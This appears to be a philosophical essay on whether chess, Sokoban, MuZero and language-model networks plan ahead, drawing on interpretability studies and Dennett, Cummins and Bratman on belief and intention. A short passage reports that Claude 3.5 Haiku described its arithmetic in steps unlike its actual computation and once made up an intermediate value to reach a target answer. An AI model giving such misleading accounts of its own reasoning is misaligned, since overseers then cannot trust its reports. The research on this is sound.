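The random patterns' results varied widely from trial to trial, but the gap is large, particularly for the player's own route. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the arrows elsewhere on the grid also changed to fit the new route, which suggests that the added patterns did more than drive the player away from certain squares.

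They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The interventions are strong evidence that the plans influence the agent's actions. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples in which the agent replaces a poor route with a better one.

### How the network builds a path

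Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain how such changes come about. They studied the connections as well as the activity of a network of the same design. Its memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers matching the squares of the game. They found that 59 of these, which they called *path channels*, hold the plan. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means that, when a box is on that square, the player will push it right.

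The network builds a route in several steps:

1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Its connections extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The connections for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative numbers, which stop the route from passing through them.
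4. If a route runs into trouble, the negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for another route.
5. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each weakens the other until the stronger one remains.
6. Other channels pick out the next step at the player's square, and the network makes that move.

Some path channels store moves for later. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel can store the second push until the first is over.

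Several experiments support this account. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Path channels also worked better than probes for changing the player's next move. Changing the channels for the player's movement succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probes. For box movements, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%.

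Taufeeque and colleagues fairly warn that a probe may draw on channels that merely vary along with the plan, as well as on those that represent it. But their conclusion that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation" is too strong as a general verdict, because Bush and colleagues steered their network well with probes and the two figures for boxes are close.

In one level, a box can go down and then right, or right and then down, and the two routes are equally good. Both routes appear in the path channels at first. The connections slightly favour "down", so the route that starts with down grows stronger and the other disappears. When the researchers cut the connections between the two sets of channels, both routes stayed active. This is better evidence that a network compares alternatives than anything we have for Leela, because it identifies the mechanism and shows what happens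 without it.

The losing route is the closest thing in these networks to Q. The network represents pushes that never take place, using the same channels and connections it uses for pushes that do. We can also see in the connections how the losing route arose and what removed it, which answers the worry about misread plans.

But the network marks the route as directions on the squares of the current grid. No part of the route is an array showing the whole grid with the box one square to the right. Some of the information about what a push does is in the connections that extend a route by one square.

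A route in the channels is an error if it goes through a wall or has a gap that the player couldn't cross. A route that loses to another is not an error, since the box could have gone that way. The case is less clear when the channels contain a complete and possible route but the player does something else. The channels were wrong if they predict the player's moves, but if they direct the moves, something interfered with them. They seem to do both, as a shopping list might if the shopper always bought exactly what was on it.

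### Searching without a board

Like Shannon's program, MuZero runs an explicit search that programmers wrote, but its search uses internal states that the network learned. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, works out each hypothetical position exactly from the rules of the game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that both programs search, but they get the model they search with from different sources.

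*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which matched AlphaZero's strength at board games and also did well at video games. It has three learned functions:

$$s_0=h(o),\qquad (r_k,s_k)=g(s_{k-1},a_k),\qquad (p_k,v_k)=f(s_k).$$

The function *h* turns an observation *o*, such as the current board, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The function *g* takes a hidden state and a possible move *a* and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward *r*. The function *f* takes a hidden state and predicts which moves are promising, *p*, and how good the situation is, *v*. To try B and the opponent's reply, MuZero applies *g* twice and evaluates the result, s<sub>2</sub>. MuZero's search uses s<sub>2</sub> where Shannon's program used the array for Q.

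Training does not require s<sub>2</sub> to follow the rules of chess, as the array had to. It takes sequences of moves from stored games, applies *g* move by move, and adjusts all three functions to improve the predictions of rewards, values and moves. The original method does not require the hidden state to match the real position, or even to contain enough information to reconstruct the board. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) describes the learning of *g* as implicit, because the network learns how one state leads to the next only by learning to predict these quantities at later times.

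Suppose two positions differ only in where a blocked pawn stands, and the same rewards, values and good moves follow from both. The network can then give them the same hidden state without doing worse in training. We could say that this state is about what the two positions have in common, or that it represents only how good the situation is and what to do about it. In both cases, it would not be about either position in particular.

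In chess, though, almost any piece may matter a few moves later. A state that supports good predictions along many lines of play must therefore keep a lot of information about where the pieces are, even though nobody programmed it to. Experiments are needed to find out how much it keeps in practice.

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) plotted the hidden states of a network trained on a simple task of driving a car up a hill. States lay close together if the car could move quickly between them, and these states also had similar values. Because the task has one starting region and one goal, states that are quickly reachable from each other tend to have similar values anyway, so the plots can't show whether the network had grouped states by the car's current situation or by their value.

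Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained versions of MuZero on nine-by-nine Go, Gomoku and three Atari video games. They added a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures of the game. They found that the hidden states were better in the board games than in the Atari games, and that planning could correct some of the model's inaccuracies. We can see these inaccuracies by comparing the decoder's picture with the board that the moves would have produced. But Guei and colleagues trained the network to allow this reconstruction and to keep its states consistent. Their results therefore show that hidden states can contain a board, but not how much of the board the original MuZero's states contain.

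*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) tested MuZero's model by its predictions. The model is meant to be *value-equivalent*, which roughly means that it should give the right values whether or not it gets anything else right. In the experiments, it had difficulty evaluating ways of playing that it had not met in training. The search partly avoids this problem because it concentrates on moves that the network already favours, where the model is more accurate.

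Training checks MuZero's predictions against sequences of moves from games that took place. If nobody plays a line, training tests its hidden states only indirectly, through their resemblance to states from lines that were played. The faulty routine described earlier could make a chess program avoid a position and so never discover the fault. MuZero's learned model has a similar weakness because it is least reliable about the moves MuZero rarely tries.

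We can describe what s<sub>2</sub> is about by separating its target from its content. The programmers' search makes its target the situation after B and the reply, because the rest of the search treats it as that situation. Its content depends on what the network learned. If it leads to a value of 9 when the position is worth 2, that is an error. If it doesn't indicate where the blocked pawn stands, that may be an omission rather than an error, as when a road map leaves out hills.

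### A position, a move or a path

| System | What does it represent? | Does it compare alternatives? | Can we identify an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's network without search | Later moves, mainly by their landing squares | Probably; it calculates rival moves largely separately | Yes, in the move it plays and in some features of the board; less clearly in a later move |
| Sokoban networks | Paths for the player and the boxes | Yes; competing routes weaken each other | Yes, if a route has a gap or breaks the rules |
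| MuZero | A hidden state in place of a position | Yes, through a search that programmers wrote | Yes, in a predicted reward or value; in the arrangement only if the state contains one |

None of these experiments found a full description of an unplayed position, like the array for Q, in a network that had to learn to look ahead. Such a network may not need one. A player who says "and then rook to h4" doesn't have to describe the other pieces, because the listener already knows where they are. Similarly, activity on h4 can stand for a later move only in combination with the rest of the network's information about the current board, and the same activity would belong to a different continuation if the pieces were different.

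The networks might still contain descriptions of whole future positions, spread across their activity in a form that nobody has yet tried to read. A probe can find only what researchers train it to find. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela would store later moves on the squares involved, and Bush and colleagues chose in advance the two facts that their probes would read.

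## Do language models represent words they have not yet written?

A language model writes one *token* (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. The network takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A program picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. This procedure doesn't require a plan, but some texts are hard to write without one. For example, the second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and rhyme with the first, and a poet who doesn't think about the rhyme until the last word may find that no rhyming word fits.

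### "Rabbit" or "habit"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024, to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that it had improvised, choosing "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line.

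To trace the choice, the researchers trained a network that is easier to interpret to imitate part of the model. This network has 30 million features, few of which are active on any one text, and researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They traced the choice back to the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the rhyme had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

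A trace through an imitation of the model may not show how the original works, so the Anthropic researchers also changed the original model's activity at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit". The earlier words changed too, and the new line was "His hunger was a powerful habit", as Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report in *What's the plan?* When the researchers suppressed the feature for the rhyme instead, the line ended in "jaguar", according to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*.

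The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" in the original line, by promoting features that are active before comparisons. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added the features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. When they added the "rabbit" features, one line ended in "a timid hare", so those features may represent the animal more than the word.

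Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their features may miss some plans. They say their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try. They chose to present successes, and say even these accounts cover a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement network leaves gaps that nobody can interpret. It also copies the model's attention, which determines which earlier tokens the model draws on, without explaining it. This matters because attention has to carry the planned word from the line break to the end of the line.

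### Tests for planning

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, proposed two tests for whether a feature is used to plan a later token. First, the later token must be among those the feature most directly promotes. Second, suppressing the feature at an earlier point must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the text. If a feature passes the first test but matters only just before the model writes the later token, the researchers count it as improvisation. They don't classify cases where the later token already appears in the prompt or where suppressing the feature produces nonsense.

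Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed both tests. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, where cues about sound seemed to combine with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab".

The same model planned in some places and improvised in others on 60 simple programming problems that it could solve, sometimes switching between the two from one token to the next. In one problem, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which has index 1 in Python. Just before the model wrote a comma after the list's name, a feature promoting "1" was active. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead and never specified what to sort by.

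Another of their examples is less convincing. The model wrote the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6 for the *n*th tetrahedral number, and they traced its plan for the "2" back to a feature active on the word "find" in the instructions. A language model processes text from left to right, so if the instructions had the usual order, "find the nth tetrahedral number", this feature was active before the model had reached the words "tetrahedral number". Suppressing the feature ruined the formula, but that shows only that it was one of the formula's causes.

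Nainani and colleagues also compared the model with its base version, which was not trained to follow instructions. The base version solved the problems that required improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning. They conclude that instruction training refines planning rather than creating it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why finding a later word in a network's activity isn't enough to show planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the model needs no plan. They require both *forward planning*, in which a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, and *backward planning*, in which the same representation causes the model to write something that prepares for it. Suppose a model has read "The capital of Texas" and has an active feature for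 "Austin". The feature may cause the model to write "Austin" two words later, but it probably doesn't cause the model to write "is" first, since "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

The choice between "a" and "an" is an example of backward planning. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model writes "an", which fits "accountant". In cases like this, switching off the features for the coming noun made "an" less likely. Strengthening them helped smaller versions that had wrongly chosen "a" to choose "an". The effect was much weaker when the researchers held the model's other features fixed, so it depends largely on intermediate steps, not just on a direct link between "accountant" and "an".

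In couplets, the same family of models showed forward planning but little backward planning. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the features for a new rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models produced that rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of up to 60%. The words in between also changed, but they led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

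### A rhyme or a word?

Maar and colleagues report planning in all 23 of the models they tested, including some with only a billion parameters. In one test, they took couplets a model had written, deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply the missing word. The model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the second line must have been leading up to that rhyme.

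The apparent contradiction with the result for Gemma-2-2B may come from a difference in method. Nainani and colleagues looked for a feature for one particular word, while Maar and colleagues tested for a whole family of rhyming words. A model could write towards some word ending in "-ight" without having selected "night".

Maar and colleagues could also change the rhyme in every model by altering its activity at the last word of the first line. This is weaker evidence of planning, because the change may make the model treat the line as if it ended in, say, "pain" instead of "brick", and then we don't need a plan to explain why the next line rhymes with "pain". Altering the activity at the line break is more informative, but it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

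Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar pattern using probes and patching. In the largest model they tested from each of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from activity at the line break than from activity at the tokens after it. But when they replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of samples. That figure is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B kept relying on the last word of the first line. The information at their line breaks had almost no effect on the rhymes they wrote, and may have been there only because activity at a line break draws on the words before it.

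In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) asked how far ahead models plan and whether they keep track of alternatives. They compressed the models' activity into short codes and measured the mutual information between codes from different stages of the calculation. The activity before an answer contained information mainly about the next token when local grammar was enough for the task, but also about later tokens when the task required looking further ahead. It also contained information about correct answers that the model didn't give, which resemble the positions a chess program examines but never plays. However, the measure doesn't show that the model used this information, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues rely on it only for comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning.

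### The deflationary reading

Suppose a feature for "rabbit" is active at the line break, and the line later ends in "rabbit". It doesn't follow that the model represents that "rabbit" will come later, because nothing in such a feature marks its word as still to come. The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues used is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text, including misspellings. Hanna and Ameisen likewise note that their planning features seem simply to represent the word.

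"Rabbit" by itself is also not a claim. It could be part of a prediction about how the line will end, an association with carrots, or one of several candidates for the last word. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the same line break, so if each meant that its word would end the line, at least one would have been wrong whatever the model wrote.

On a deflationary reading, the feature helps cause a later word without representing it. Someone who has just heard about rabbits may likewise be more likely to mention one later without planning to. Even the change in the middle of the line might come from association alone, because an active "rabbit" feature could promote any phrase that often appears near the word, such as "like a".

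Some of the evidence from Haiku doesn't fit well with the idea that the feature simply makes its word more likely. In the carrot couplet, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened "green" at one token after another, and the last word changed only when they did this at the line break. If the feature simply made its word more likely, the intervention should have had some effect at other tokens too. The added words also tended to appear at the end of the line, but if the model had just become more likely to write "green", it would probably have written it sooner.

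The line break therefore seems to work rather like the variable CURRENT_POSITION in Cummins's chess machine. The rest of the network usually used whatever word the experimenters put there as the ending, and wrote a line that led up to it. The feature specifies the word, while its position and the way the network uses it make it about the end of the next line, so the feature itself doesn't need to contain anything that means "later".

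A defender of the deflationary reading can reply that this only describes the causes in more detail. That is true, but the same could be said of the array for Q. If a state's use helps determine what it represents, as Millikan and Shea think, these details are the relevant ones. They support the stronger reading for Haiku and perhaps Gemma-3-27B, but not for Llama-3.1-70B, where the activity at the line break had almost no effect.

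Other experiments could further distinguish the two readings. Researchers could add a word that needs an unusual preparation, one the model has rarely seen near that word. If the model still prepared for it correctly, association would not explain why. They could also ask for much longer lines and check whether the word still appears only at the end. Another test would be to prevent the model from writing "rabbit" at the end of the line. If the feature only promotes the word, the model should write the next most likely word instead. If the network is using the feature as the line's ending, it might add a few words so that it can still end the line with "rabbit".

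### Words that never come

A feature may also be linked to a word that the model never writes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduce a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$ of a model, they calculate

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t,$$

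where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity at that layer and token *t*, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activity in the last layer at the same token or a later one. This gives the average effect of a small change in the first on the second, over a thousand texts. From it they derive, for every token the model can write, a pattern of activity that tends to make the model write that token now or later.

Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was at the top of the lens's list, though the sentence didn't mention oranges. In another experiment, they added the pattern for "lightning" while the model was reading a message that asked whether it could detect an implanted thought. The model wrote "lightning" only when it reached the point in its answer where it had to name the thought.

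The second result is further evidence that such patterns can do more than make the model write a word at the first opportunity. But together the experiments make it harder to infer a future word from an active feature. "Orange" wasn't a prediction about the sentence, and whether "lightning" appeared depended on what the model had to write.

Gurnee and colleagues found something closer to a representation of the future as such when they asked a model two questions about the same passage. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared among the lens's top words while the model was reading the passage. It did not appear when they asked only for the next word, though the model correctly gave an adjective. A model can evidently prepare for a certain kind of word without activating the pattern it would use to name it.

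### Training a model to look ahead

In these experiments, researchers had to work out afterwards which later token, if any, a hidden state corresponded to. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, instead trained models so that each hidden state predicts a particular later token. In one example, a small Sudoku puzzle, the first empty cell seems able to hold 1 or 3, but a later cell can hold only 3, so the first must be 1. A model that fills the first cell before considering the later one may choose wrongly.

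At selected places, their model pauses before writing. It feeds its own hidden state back in as though it were the next piece of text, and repeats this for several steps without choosing any tokens. Training adds a penalty for bad predictions,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}=-\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j=1}^{\tau}\log p(x_{i+j}\mid x_{\le i},\,z_{i,1},\dots,z_{i,\tau}),$$

where *S* is the set of selected places, τ is the number of steps, $x_{i+j}$ is the token *j* places later in the correct text, and the *z*'s are the hidden states. The first hidden state learns to predict the next token, the second learns to predict the one after, and so on. Each can draw on the others, so a prediction about a later cell can change the prediction for the first. The model then writes only the first token.

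| Percentage correct | Ordinary training | Extra "pause" tokens | Latent look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| Sudoku, 9 × 9 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA, a reasoning test | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Maze | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

The models with pause tokens also had extra steps for calculation, but they were not trained to predict later tokens in those steps. Extra calculation alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gains, though the gain in mazes was small.

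Training gives each of these hidden states a target from the correct solution, so a state that predicts a 4 where the solution has a 3 is wrong. A state that predicts the right number is accurate even if the model later fills in the wrong one and the predicted number never appears. Noci and colleagues interpret these states as combining several possible continuations, so a state's content may be less definite than its target.

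### Plans in writing

Maar and colleagues call a plan *implicit* if it exists only in a model's hidden activity and *explicit* if the model writes it out. Suppose a model writes "I will end the next line with 'rabbit'" before it begins the line. Any reader of English can tell which word the sentence is about, where that word should come, and whether the finished line follows the plan, because the sentence's words have a public meaning whether or not the model understands them.

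A written account may still be a poor guide to what the network does. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, and it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But their trace showed that one path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and that the model then combined the two. In another case, the model started from a target answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it, although its written steps appeared to work towards the answer.

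A written plan can also guide a model, because the model rereads it each time it writes another token. We could test this by changing "rabbit" to "habit" in the plan before the model writes the line. If the line still ended in "rabbit", we would conclude that the model hadn't followed the plan, but we would not doubt what the plan meant. If we changed a hidden feature and the line stayed the same, we might doubt that we had labelled the feature correctly, because our only evidence for its meaning is what activates it and what it does.

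## Does looking ahead show that a system has beliefs, goals or intentions?

A chess player might believe that she will lose a rook, fear that she will lose it, or suppose that she will to see what would follow. The content is the same each time, but her attitude towards it differs. Philosophers call such states, which also include wanting and intending, *propositional attitudes*. Even if the array for Q describes a position, we still have to ask whether the program has an attitude towards that position and, if so, which one.

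### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers a player who wants to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, the player would apply the laws of nature to the machine's circuits and trace every current until the machine printed a move. This would work in principle but take far too long. People mostly take this stance when something has gone wrong, as when they predict that the computer won't reply because it isn't plugged in.

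From the *design stance*, the player predicts the program's move by following its instructions and assuming that every part works as designed. This is easy for the two-move tree, since anyone can work out that A is worth 3 and B is worth 2. But Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict in this way.

The player can instead take the *intentional stance* and treat the computer as a rational opponent. The player ascribes goals to it, such as checkmate and winning pieces, along with information about the board, and then works out the most reasonable move. The prediction fails if the program is less rational than the player assumed, for example if it looks only one move ahead for each side and captures a queen although this allows a forced mate soon afterwards. The player can correct the prediction by ascribing less information to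 the program. Dennett points out that as these corrections accumulate, the player returns to the design stance.

In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as something whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He did not claim that a chess-playing computer really has them, and we would make the same predictions if we called its beliefs "belief-analogues". Taking the intentional stance is a practical decision. The same person can take it when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

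On a stronger view, such attributions can be true. In their 2026 paper *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein count Dennett's later work as *interpretationist*. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and beliefs and desires best explain that behaviour. On their view, what happens inside the system is not directly relevant.

On either view, we could ascribe beliefs and desires to a program that doesn't look ahead. One program for noughts and crosses might search ahead, while another looks up each position in a table prepared in advance. If they make the same moves, the intentional stance works equally well for both. Dennett accepts this consequence. We can make an intentional prediction without assuming any particular design, so its success can't confirm one. Researchers therefore had to look inside Leela's network to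 find out whether it represented later moves.

Dennett says that a theorist who gives content to an internal event takes out "a loan of intelligence", because the theory now needs something intelligent enough to understand that content. The theorist repays the loan by explaining the understanding in terms of simpler mechanisms. For minimax look-ahead, we can do this in full. When we say that the program "knows" B is bad, we can explain this by routines that list moves, change numbers and compare scores, none of which could play chess alone.

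### The queen that comes out early

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program say of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet Dennett said that the rival program contained no explicit statement that the queen should come out early. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks how this information could be in the system without a representation with that content.

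Cummins first sets aside a less interesting possibility, in which a rule tells the system to make a goal of moving its highest-rated piece. Early in the game that piece is the queen, so the system would construct an explicit goal of moving the queen even though the program's text doesn't mention it. Cummins is interested in systems that never construct such a goal, and he describes several.

The information may be implicit in the order of the program's steps. Cummins gives the example of a program for finding faults in circuits, which checks the capacitors only after it has checked the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, its state carries the information that the power supply works, although nothing in its memory records this. Similarly, a chess program might consider its least valuable pieces first, and turn to the queen only if no other move scores well. If its scoring favours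 aggressive moves, few moves will score well at the start of a game, and the program will soon turn to the queen.

The information may also depend on the surroundings. Directions that say only when to turn left or right can lead someone to Cummins's house, but nobody can work out where the house is without following them or using a map. Similarly, a chess program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents exploit until it can protect its knights only by moving its queen. Cummins says that bringing the queen out is then really the opponent's goal.

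Finally, the program might contain the instruction to move the queen early in the game. Even then, Cummins denies that the system believes it should. The system carries out the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The programmer believed the rule, but the system can't reason from it or test it against evidence. The text of the program may be stored on the same computer, but a different system, the interpreter, reads it.

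The description "it thinks it should get its queen out early" predicts the behavior of all these programs equally well in ordinary games, but not in unusual ones. Against a beginner who never threatens the knights, the program with poor tactics might leave its queen on its starting square, while the program with the explicit instruction would still bring it out. A programmer who wanted to stop the early queen moves would also have to change something different in each program.

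Rohin Shah raises a similar problem about much more serious predictions in a comment on jbkjr's essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021). People who argue that AI could be dangerous often predict that a system will pursue a goal in circumstances unlike any we have seen. Shah asks why the intentional stance should keep working in those circumstances, even though it may have worked in every case so far. jbkjr replies that we can require an intentional model to predict new cases too, but agrees that we need further assumptions about the system's mechanism to explain why it would.

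Look-ahead could help explain why a system pursues the same goal in new circumstances. A program that looks up its moves in a table has no move for a position that isn't there, but a search can work out the consequences of moves in a position nobody has seen before and choose between them using the same scoring method. Finding a search inside a system therefore gives us some reason to expect it to pursue the same goal in new circumstances. How strong that reason is depends on how accurately the system models the effects of its moves. MuZero's learned model, for example, is least reliable about moves it rarely tries.

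### From a representation to a belief

The queen example shows that we can usefully ascribe a belief without finding a matching representation. A system can also have a representation without the matching belief. Cummins says that a representation counts as knowledge or belief only if the system can use it as a premise in reasoning and can assess it against evidence. The array for the current position comes fairly close to meeting both conditions, because the search starts from it and the program updates it when the opponent moves. But a program that never learns can't assess much else.

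Storing information is not enough for a system to have beliefs. Dennett imagines a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. He has the information in one sense, but not in the sense that would help him act. A chess program would be in the same situation if it had a library of positions that none of its routines could read.

The program can use the array for Q to reason to a score, but people also reason from things they don't believe. Someone can suppose that it is raining and conclude that the match would be cancelled, while knowing that it is dry. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) lists supposition as a separate attitude from belief, desire and intention. Supposition fits the array for Q much better than belief does, and we can look for the attitude closest to each of the other parts of the search.

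| Part of the search | Nearest attitude | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Array for the current position | Belief about the board | The program accepts any legal move that someone types |
| Array for Q | Supposition | Only the stage of the search distinguishes it from a belief |
| Step from B and the reply to Q | Belief that B would allow Q | The program keeps only the score |
| Scores of 3 for A and 2 for B | Preference for A | The program can't reconsider how it scores positions |
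| Choice of A | Decision | Nothing is left of it after the move |

Minimax gives A its value of 3 by assuming that the opponent will choose the reply worth 3, but this does not mean that the program *expects* that reply. If the opponent chooses the reply worth 5, the program has made no mistake, because its calculation showed only that A was worth at least 3. A program that gave each reply a probability would come closer to having an expectation.

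Bridewell, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems*, mentions surprise as another sign of belief. Someone who believes that a toaster is plugged in will be surprised if the bread comes out untoasted. Shannon's program has no such state. After an unlikely reply, it searches from the new position as it would from any other. A programmer could easily add a signal for unlikely replies, but Bridewell warns that connecting a few thin representations in this way would not give a system beliefs in the ordinary sense.

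Desire is no easier to identify. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Belief has a matching definition in terms of desire, so we have to ascribe the two together, and one action may fit several combinations. For example, the program that captured the queen and was later mated may have wanted to win and believed the capture was safe, or it may have wanted the queen more than the win.

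If a chess program captures a queen and gets mated, a deeper search can help us tell whether it valued the queen more than avoiding mate or failed to see the mate. Suppose we let the program search deeply enough to reach the mate, and it then leaves the queen alone. Its scoring must have ranked avoiding mate above winning a queen all along, so it made the capture because its earlier search missed the mate. We couldn't run this test on a program that played from a fixed table. Look-ahead doesn't prove that a program has desires, but it can show which desire we should ascribe if we ascribe any.

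### Does the plan last?

An intention has to do more than cause one move. Bridewell draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described several roles that intentions play. They store the result of a decision until it is time to act. They commit a person to that result, so that the person doesn't have to keep deciding and other people can rely on it. They also constrain further plans. Someone who intends to walk to the bakery can plan to have a sandwich tomorrow, but can't plan to buy more than they can carry.

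Shannon's program does none of this. It plays A, discards its search, and starts a new one on its next turn. It may then abandon the continuation that made A look good, and nothing in the program registers the change. If a programmer made it store the best line and follow it as long as the opponent replied as assumed, the program would be storing the result of a decision. But the stored line would have no other plans to constrain, so we would have little reason to call it an intention rather than a way to save time.

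Leela's forgotten puzzles, in which the final layers override the winning move, show how a system can consider a plan without adopting it. It is more natural to say that the network considered the sacrifice and chose another move than that it intended the sacrifice and failed to make it. We would say the latter if we read every representation of a future move as an intention.

The Sokoban network comes much closer to having intentions. The routes stored in its path channels guide later moves and constrain one another, as Bratman says intentions do, though on a small scale. The network can't use these plans for anything else, such as telling someone about them.

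This last limitation may matter. Bridewell describes research by Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe on when people call an action intentional. People look for skill, so a beginner who hits the bullseye once by luck doesn't count as having hit it intentionally. They also look for awareness that the action fulfils the intention. A woman who means to donate her coat lacks this awareness if she takes a box to the donation centre without knowing that her mother has put the coat in it. Bridewell suggests that we could test an artificial system for a limited kind of awareness by asking whether it can report which intention it is carrying out. A language model can at least produce such reports, though they may not be accurate.

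### Goldstein and Levinstein on ChatGPT

To assess whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether the models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is strong, but that the question about dispositions is open.

One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5" and "D6". The training never described the board or the rules, but the model still learned to give legal moves high probabilities. Probes could read from its activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered this activity, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. In another test, they left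 all games with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and the model did equally well on those games.

Goldstein and Levinstein use results like these to argue that language models satisfy the main theories of representation. The models' states carry information about the world and affect what the models write. Some states also share the structure of what they represent. For example, GPT-3 could work out the numerical codes for shades of blue after seeing only examples for reds. Training also selects states for their usefulness in prediction, as teleosemantics requires. But some researchers think that Othello-GPT relies on thousands of separate rules of thumb, and Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this would make its behaviour seem less psychological.

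Othello-GPT is good evidence of representation but not of desire, since it could represent every square correctly without having anything like a desire to win. It was trained to predict the next move in a list, whether or not the move was good, and the probes read the current board rather than a planned one.

The evidence about action is more mixed. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had already played the other role. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests the model can reason strategically, but the earlier game was also part of the text the model was continuing, which alone might have changed its offer.

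Coding agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a code editor, are stronger evidence of beliefs and intentions. They can divide a task into parts, write a list of steps and follow it, run tests, and change their approach when a test fails. A written plan can do much of what Bratman expected of intentions, because it stores a decision, guides many later actions and limits what the agent does next. A failed test gives the agent evidence about the code, so the agent's representations of it can satisfy Cummins's conditions for belief better than Shannon's arrays do.

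Goldstein and Levinstein raise several difficulties for this interpretation. One is that the agent's goals come from the user's instructions. That objection seems weak, since an employee can intend to finish tasks her employer gave her. Another is that agents start each session without memories of earlier ones. But many human intentions last only an afternoon, and a file of notes could carry an agent's plan into the next session.

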